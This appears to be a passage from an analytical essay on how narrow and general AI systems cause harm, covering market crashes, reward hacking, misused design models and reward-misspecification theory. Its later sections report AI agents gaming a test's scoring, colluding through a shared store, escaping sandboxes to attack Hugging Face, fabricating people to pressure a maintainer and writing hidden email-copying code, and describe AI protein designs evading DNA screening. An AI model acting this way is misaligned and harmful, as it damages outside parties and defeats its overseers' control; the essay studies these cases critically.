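The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. It used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company mixed manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

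According to the two staffs, the proxy failed because of how other programs responded:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They soon held about 3,300 more than they had sold.
2. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them into a falling market.
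3. Few outside buyers were left, and the fast traders began passing contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

If traders reselling the same contracts to one another push the volume from 20,000 a minute to 60,000, the program's target rises from 1,800 to 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

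At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed because buyers had come back. The fund's program, which had not changed, kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising.

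Some individual shares fell further. Many trading firms had set their programs to shut down if prices moved too far, and staff then had to check whether the prices were real. This protected each firm, but with so many programs off, some shares had almost no buyers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes, which firms posted at absurd prices to satisfy a rule that they must always offer a quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. Switching off a narrow program can therefore cause damage itself if other people rely on it.

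After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. Sales at half price were not cancelled, so those sellers bore the loss. The main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

### Who caused it?

The day after the staffs' report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit." The owner of the Chicago exchange objected to the emphasis on Waddell & Reed, whose sales made up just over 1 percent of the day's volume in those contracts.

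In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. This practice is called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders on the exchange's books for that contract. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance.

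Sarao's admission is weak evidence about the cause, because he had good reason to agree with the prosecutors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he first faced charges that carried up to 380 years in prison, and he got a year of home detention after helping the government catch other cheats. Moreover, by the CFTC's own account, his program's orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall.

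Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the market, millisecond by millisecond. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found that nervous markets and the fund's selling were enough to explain it. Sarao's orders sat well away from the current price, and imbalances that deep in the order book had little or no relationship with later price movements. The study couldn't rule out that some program had been watching for distant orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knew how the programs worked.

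Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the fall. Reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late, and prices started to recover immediately after. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the labelling to catch up.

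On any of these accounts, nobody wanted the market to crash and no program represented a crash as a goal. People had chosen the fund's settings, and Sarao had intended to deceive, but the plunge took less than five minutes, leaving people hardly any time to think.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 a fault in the router cost Knight more than $460 million.

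The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally made that code stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. In 2012 Knight wrote a replacement and reused the switch that had turned on the old code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the switch started the old code, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

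Customers had placed 212 orders. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't have.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to an automatic stop. While engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which spread the fault to those as well. Knight's staff had general intelligence and full control of the machines, but they still took 45 minutes to stop a program that wasn't resisting them, because they first had to work out which program was faulty.

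A trivial counting error in the router became a disaster because Knight had given the program fast access to the whole market and a great deal of credit. The case is better evidence about the danger of giving a program that much reach than about badly chosen objectives, since the router wasn't pursuing any objective too well.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those that had moved 30 percent or more from their opening prices, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that one of the hardest hit, Wizzard Software, had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, said in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012) that rules adopted after the flash crash had limited the damage. Those rules allowed exchanges to halt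 trading in a single stock and specified in advance which trades they might cancel. Knight itself needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

### What makes a domain resettable

An exchange can undo a trade because it has a complete record of who owned what beforehand and both sides have agreed to accept its ruling. Ownership of a share is itself a record, so correcting the record restores the earlier state. If the frogs in a forest died out, a complete list of them wouldn't help anyone bring them back.

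How quickly exchanges act also matters, because they can reset a market only until the damage spreads beyond trading records. They cancelled the worst trades of May 2010 the same day, before people had spent the money. If prices had stayed that low for a month, companies would have failed and people would have lost their jobs, and cancelling the trades would not have reversed either.

### A drug-design program with its preference reversed

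The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists said they had never considered the question. Their software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the talk they made it favour them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software produced about 40,000 candidates. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took under six hours. The candidates included a known nerve agent and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

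The program became no more intelligent when the company reversed the program's objective, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis evidently applies to narrow programs too. But people knowingly chose the harmful objective, so the experiment is evidence about misuse. It gives no reason to expect that a program designed to find medicines would drift towards designing poisons.

A well-intentioned search might go wrong more like Thomas Midgley's search for a safe refrigerant, which led to CFCs. A design program given the same requirements might well have chosen them too, because nobody in 1928 knew that a refrigerant could damage the ozone layer. The damage also required decades of mass production, so a program that only suggested the molecule would not have caused it by itself.

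### Proteins and DNA orders

Scientists who want a particular protein can order the DNA that encodes it from a company. Many of these companies screen orders for genes that encode toxins or come from dangerous organisms. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could help someone get round this screening.

Researchers used protein-design software to produce more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and biosecurity screening systems didn't consistently catch them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The systems used similarity to known threats as a proxy for danger, but the software could change a protein's code while perhaps preserving its function.

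The team then helped to repair the screening. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team worked with four DNA companies and spent ten months on the problem before publishing. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA companies around the world received the patch. The updated systems did much better, though they still missed about 3 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

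The study tested the screening with variants that existed only as computer files. The researchers predicted whether the variants would work but did not make them. The study matters mainly because it showed that a safeguard built before these design tools existed had become unreliable without anyone noticing, and that people could close most of the gap once they looked.

### A design is not a substance

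Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made none of its 40,000 molecules. Some might be impossible to make, and others might be harmless, since their toxicity was only a prediction. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone would also have to make and evaluate a biological design to learn whether it had any practical use.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the software is dangerous by itself, but a weaker one to the idea that it helps dangerous people. The company's scientists pointed out that many firms will make a molecule to order with few checks. A good list of candidate molecules could save a lot of work for someone who already has the money and the laboratory.

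How much work it saves is hard to say. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, found a lack of data on the biosecurity risks of these tools. According to one of its figures, biological models are limited in their ability to predict how an organism causes disease. This matters because a poison or toxin can't copy itself. To threaten a species the way the chytrid fungus does, the designed agent would have to reproduce, and anything that reproduces is far more complicated than a single molecule.

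Narrow models have begun to help people design things that copy themselves. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the researchers had kept viruses that do out of the models' training data. People still had to choose a well-understood virus as the starting point, build the DNA and run the tests.

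### What a narrow system would need

To cause an extinction by itself, a program would need to be able to act without a person carrying out each step. It would have to act in a domain that people can't reset, and the harm would have to spread or persist until it reached every member of the species.

A program that controls the pumps on a large farm, with crop yield as its only objective, could draw so much groundwater that a nearby spring dries up. A snail species that lived only in that spring would then die out. The program could cause this extinction without any data about the snail and without inventing anything.

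| | Does it act without people? | Can people reset the domain? | Does the harm spread or persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The fund's selling program** | Yes | Mostly | It spread between markets, for less than half an hour |
| **Knight's router** | Yes | Partly | The losses persisted, mainly at Knight |
| **A molecule-design model** | No | Yes, by deleting the designs | Only if somebody makes the substance, and then it depends on the substance |
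| **The imaginary pump controller** | Yes | No, once the last snail is dead | Yes |

A narrow program could therefore destroy a species if the species lives in one small place. But the farmer could have done the same with a timer, and farmers have dried up desert springs without any software. Artificial intelligence adds very little to the damage the pumps already make possible.

Human extinction is far harder for such a program to cause, because neither trading software nor a pump controller can affect nearly enough people. An engineered disease might, but somebody would have to make and release what a design model had designed. Some laboratories already let software choose the next experiment and robots carry it out. Connecting a design model to such a laboratory would remove some of the human steps, but people would still have to stock the laboratory and could refuse.

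### Fishing, oil and land clearing

The most likely way for narrow AI to harm other species on a large scale is by speeding up industries that already harm them, though there is little evidence that it has done so.

Tuna fleets are one of the better examples. Crews set thousands of floating objects adrift because tuna gather under them, and fit them with buoys that use sonar and report by satellite. Researchers working with the fishing industry have trained models to estimate from the sonar how much tuna is under each buoy, so crews can skip the empty ones. That weakens the protection scarce animals get from being expensive to find. But the published studies measure how accurate the estimates are, not how many more tuna the fleets have caught because of them.

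ExxonMobil forecast in a 2019 press release that Microsoft's data and machine-learning tools could help raise its output in Texas and New Mexico by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Even if the forecast came true, the increase would be about 0.05 percent of world oil production.

The well-documented uses of AI related to land clearing are mostly by people who search satellite images for illegal logging. Others use similar methods to find fishing boats that have turned off their tracking signals. These uses don't prove that AI does more good than harm to wildlife. Conservation groups publish their methods, but a company that had found a cheaper way to clear forest would have little reason to, so the lack of evidence that AI is used to clear land should reassure people only slightly.

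### Which rules cover narrow models

Regulators set rules for trading programs based on what the programs do, regardless of whether they are intelligent. Since 2011 the US has required brokers to keep controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond a preset limit, and the SEC penalised Knight for breaking this rule. The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

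Rules for AI models more often depend on generality. The EU's AI Act places duties on "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of models that wouldn't count, however much computing power went into training them, such as one that only plays chess or one that only models the weather. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, likewise applies only to models built for general use.

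Generality is a reasonable proxy for danger if the worry is a system that finds its own ways to reach a goal, but it leaves out specialised biological models whose designs could be dangerous if people used them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took account of this. It required companies to report very large models and set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

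That leaves the companies that make DNA as the main checkpoint in the United States. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. According to Legis1, a policy-tracking service, they had not done so when the Congressional Research Service wrote its report.

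## Flawed objectives in a narrow and a general agent

The drug-design software proposed poisons because its owners told it to. An AI system can also go wrong when everyone involved means well, if it raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2016 a program OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game collected points by circling and never finished the race. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers during a cybersecurity test, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. These agents were language models that could run software and work for days without human help.

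OpenAI trained both systems partly by *reinforcement learning*. The system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designers want, and *reward hacking* means exploiting the difference between the two to get a high reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of language models rewarded by a program trained to predict human ratings. These models often produce text that the program scores very highly but people rate badly.

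### The boat-racing program

The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward because it assumed they would reflect success in the race.

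The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them each time. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet the program scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

Circling scored more than finishing because the targets kept reappearing. For example, if the course had 40 targets worth 10 points each, a boat that hit them all and finished would earn 400 points. A boat circling through three targets that reappeared every 10 seconds would earn 180 points a minute and pass that total within three minutes.

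The targets were meant to guide the program towards the finish. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, used the boat to illustrate how rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best, unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest version, a potential-based reward pays only for the change in some measure of progress, Φ. If Φ rises by one for every metre nearer the finish, moving 100 metres forward earns 100 points and moving 100 metres back costs 100. A boat that passes through three positions and returns to the first earns

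(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (Φ₁ − Φ₃) = 0

so circling is worthless. This works well for a race because anyone can measure the distance left. It is much harder to write down a Φ for how well a school educates its pupils.

Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, and thought a little human feedback might have prevented it. The program could not affect anything outside the game, however skilful it became.

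### Making the agent more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when an agent becomes more capable while its flawed reward stays the same. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a "true" reward, which they used to judge the agents but not to train them. They then made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

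In five of the nine cases, larger agents scored worse on the true reward. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little, but larger agents stopped it on the slip road.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 50 miles an hour. If it waits, the other 20 can do 60, and the average speed of all 21 is 20 × 60 ÷ 21, or about 57. Keeping the car on the slip road raises the reward, which is the average speed, but its driver never gets to work.

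The change from merging to stopping was sudden, as were the changes in three of the other cases. A developer who tested only the smaller agent would have seen it drive sensibly and had little warning of the change.

The results also depend on what the researchers counted as the true objective. In the COVID simulation, a larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because restrictions without visible illness would be politically unpopular, which the agent's reward did not take into account. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger agent.

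More capability did no harm in some cases. Larger Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, flew better and also scored more points, which was the true aim. Rewards that left something out or measured the wrong thing seem to have been riskier than those that only got the weights wrong. Larger agents did worse under four of the five rewards in the first group and one of the four in the second. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and one of the weightings that seemed safe did harm when the agent trained for longer.

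All of these agents were narrow. The traffic agent, for example, could only speed up or slow down the cars it controlled. The study is therefore good evidence that an optimiser can become more harmful within its domain without general intelligence, but it can't show what happens when an agent finds a way out of that domain.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent had to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, to prove that its attack had worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

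OpenAI later invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. Agents that got stuck began to look for ways to cheat.
2. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
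3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task.
4. They expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flag, so they divided up the work of finding a way to fool it.
5. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring.

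The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not turned on any software to read their records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published in August, still described them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring. I find METR's account more convincing, because agents that already had the flags had little use for the answers.

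METR inferred these motives from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had other AI agents do much of the reading. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that its AI readers sometimes made the attackers' behaviour seem more innocent than it was, and couldn't rule out that they had misled it in other ways.

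Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so not every agent was simply maximising its own score. METR found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general tendency to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this tendency came from training, in which models had learned to work together.

### Why cheating looked worthwhile

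OpenAI found 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

Under the scoring, an agent with an impossible task could not lower its score by cheating. *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Financiarul's Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating.

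Say that a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that a cheat goes undetected with probability *q*. Honesty on an impossible task earns 0, and cheating earns *q* on average, so cheating pays even if it hardly ever works. If getting caught costs an extra penalty *c*, cheating earns

*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*

which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, cheating pays if it succeeds more than half the time. With a penalty of 9, it has to succeed more than nine times in ten. A penalty might also encourage agents to hide their cheating better, and it does nothing if nobody checks.

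The July test was meant to measure the models, not train them, so its scoring can't have taught them to cheat. But earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to the original, copied it, and received the reward. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on.

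### Who stopped it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents on an earlier run of the same test that were leaving one another messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software store made it crash, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the store down, replaced it with one that had new restrictions, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to reach the internet. These were new runs, so no agent had resisted being switched off.

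The attack on Hugging Face began to fade early on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these then tried to work out why their access had failed, and at least one decided to wait for the service to recover.

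OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator control over part of its research computers. The following day, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, and it then stopped the test. By 25 July, it had stopped all use and training of the research model that was mainly responsible.

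The lasting damage seems to have been small. The agents reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service, copied four private collections of code and took some private data. The two companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild machines, but nobody can undo the exposure of private information. One agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never took effect.

### The UK test runs and later incidents

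The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own work that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models with the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, or 8 percent, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 such actions.

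In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and its staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It also hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and faulty instructions led some of them to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. Yet agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI couldn't tell whether the agents understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so 8 percent is a poor guide to how often other agents would do this.

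In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first seen the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, but by September it thought that models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard. It still ranked the break-in as the most severe case it had found. Financiarul's summary of the October Fortune article mentions more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

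Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, so it may not have been reward hacking.

People close to these events disagree about what they mean for the future. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that the July break-in was a significant loss of control, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. His business depends on people sharing AI models freely, but his company was also the victim of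 the attack. An attack that two companies could largely repair is weak evidence for or against a risk of human extinction.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Boat program, 2016 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What was optimised?** | Points in a game | Mainly a passing score, as the agents thought the test would award it |
| **What was left out?** | Finishing the race | Staying within the task, and the security of other people's systems |
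| **What gave it reach?** | Only the boat's controls | OpenAI's computers and many copies of the models, plus internet access and passwords that the agents found |
| **How much general intelligence took part?** | None in the program | A great deal, including planning, dividing up work and finding new means |
| **Could anyone stop or undo it?** | Anyone could close the game | Hugging Face cut off access on the third day; the companies could repair the systems but not undo the copying |

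Both systems had a measure that rewarded results regardless of how they got them. The same kind of flaw did far more harm in 2026 because the agents could find means outside their task. Chess programs and satnavs can use only what people give them. OpenAI gave its agents a great deal, including computers and several days to work. It tried to withhold internet access, but the agents got it anyway.

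The agents also understood much more than the boat program, which did not represent the fact that the race was supposed to end. Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Like Clark's whale owner, they could understand the harm without giving it enough weight to stop.

But this isn't a controlled experiment, because the model, the tools, the number of agents and the network access all differed. The boat program would have been harmless even on OpenAI's research network, because it could only steer. A single July agent with no shared software store would probably have done much less damage, however clever it was. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from general intelligence and how much from everything OpenAI had connected to the agents.

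Some newer results come closer to varying one thing at a time. In the July test, OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could write while working on a problem. Agents allowed more reasoning were generally more likely to join the message board. More reasoning may lead to more cheating, but agents that run longer also have more time to come across the board.

AISI tested seven models on the same challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The models also differed in their training, so the gap may not be due to capability.

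Training clearly affects how a model pursues a goal. OpenAI said the research model behind most of the July attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had trained the model to be unusually persistent. Financiarul also reports an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

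After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early results, that tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test. If the result holds up, an agent's general abilities make such an attack possible, but whether it attempts one depends heavily on how people set it up.

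## What theory says about incomplete objectives

The boat program and the July agents both did well on a measure that left out something people wanted. A few examples can't show whether that usually ends badly, but two papers address the question with theorems. One concludes that a strong enough optimiser destroys whatever its objective omits, and the proof doesn't require the optimiser to be intelligent. In the other paper, simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. That is hard to reconcile with the fungus that has wiped out frogs, because its behaviour is simple.

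### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that he was writing about monetary policy. People now apply this observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, to all kinds of proxies, usually in the form that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

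How much harm this does depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose exam marks are the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally between candidates and both follow a bell curve. If a candidate scores 20 marks above average, then on average 10 of those marks come from ability and 10 from luck. A university that raises its pass mark still gets more able students, though they are only half as far above average in ability as their marks suggest. *Photons = Tokens* uses a model of this kind and concludes that stronger optimisation doesn't help, but by its formula the real gain keeps growing with the score.

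Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 candidates sit an exam, and ten who know very little have stolen the answers and get full marks. Two honest candidates also get full marks. A university that admits everyone above 60 percent gets mostly able students, but if it requires full marks, ten of the twelve students it admits will have cheated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes how, as large errors become more common, optimising the proxy goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "strong" only for cases where the true goal falls to its lowest possible value as the score rises. Its definitions don't assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal.

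Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models. They optimised a model increasingly hard against a program that predicted human ratings. The predicted rating kept rising, while the "true" score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this score also came from a program standing in for human judges, so the experiment is weaker evidence about real people's preferences.

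Even a small mistake in an objective can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can wait at a useful halfway stage or go on to its goal. If the goal is worth 100 points and the agent then earns nothing for about 1,000 steps, going for the goal earns roughly 0.1 points a step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points for every step at the halfway stage, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. The proxy leaves nothing out, and its only error is the reward at the halfway stage.

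### When everything draws on the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine whose proxy counts only some of the things people value. All of these things, which they call attributes, draw on limited resources, and the machine raises its proxy as far as the resources allow. They prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum:

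1. Assume that the machine has settled but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering that attribute a little would free some resources.
3. The machine could spend them on something the proxy counts.
4. The proxy could therefore still rise, so the machine had not settled after all.

Nothing in this proof requires foresight or understanding. Blind trial and error would do, if it went on for long enough.

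Suppose an owner has 10 square kilometres of land, uses *x* for production and leaves *y* as habitat. The true value of the land is log *x* + log *y*, so each halving of the habitat lowers that value by the same amount. The machine's proxy includes only *x*.

| Production, *x* | Habitat, *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

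The proxy rises all the way down the table. The true value rises too until the land is evenly split, then falls without limit as the habitat shrinks to nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of true value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then, for any *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with each thing it counts will eventually bring the true value down to *u* or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, this result fails for at least one incomplete proxy. The land example meets the conditions if the attributes are log *x* and log *y*, which can fall without limit.

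The result can fail in several ways:

- Production and habitat may be interchangeable. If the true value is *x* + *y*, it stays at 10 however the machine divides the land.
- The loss may have a floor. If the true value is 2√*x* + √*y*, raising *x* from 1 to 10 destroys all the habitat but increases the value from 5 to 6.3. The best possible value is 7.1, at *x* = 8.
- Production may depend on the habitat. If the crops need wild bees that live there, clearing the last of it reduces the harvest, and the machine stops earlier. A disease with a single host has a similar brake.
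- The machine may lack reach. In the table, a machine that starts at *x* = 2 and can't push *x* above 8 never leaves the owner worse off than before.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, optimising an incomplete objective does harm, but not catastrophic harm. A website's owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only the first two. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, their sum is 16. The best possible sum is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising the proxy moves the four to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the sum to about 14.1, less than if they had been left alone.

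*Consequences of Misaligned AI* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. On the paper's NeurIPS review page, a referee restated the theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if the world contains arbitrarily bad states. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS also questioned how well the results apply to real systems. The loss in the land example is unlimited because the logarithm makes losing all the habitat infinitely bad, and few people would put an infinite value on one snail in one spring. But the proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum, which is zero for a species, doesn't need the logarithm.

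That result fits some of the earlier cases well. The boat program could spend its time circling or finishing the race, and the time it spent finishing fell to zero. Some rare frog species also died out, while the chytrid fungus survived in common ones. The whales fit less well, because the owner's objective in Clark's model includes them and the owner still kills them all. A species can therefore go extinct without being left out of the objective. Knight's router doesn't fit at all, since it lost money without improving any score.

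### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's values a proxy would need to contain before a very capable agent could safely optimise it. They study *outcome-based* objectives, which score only what happens, not how it came about. Rewarding a program for every cancer it cures is outcome-based, but scoring it on how closely it copies a surgeon's movements is not.

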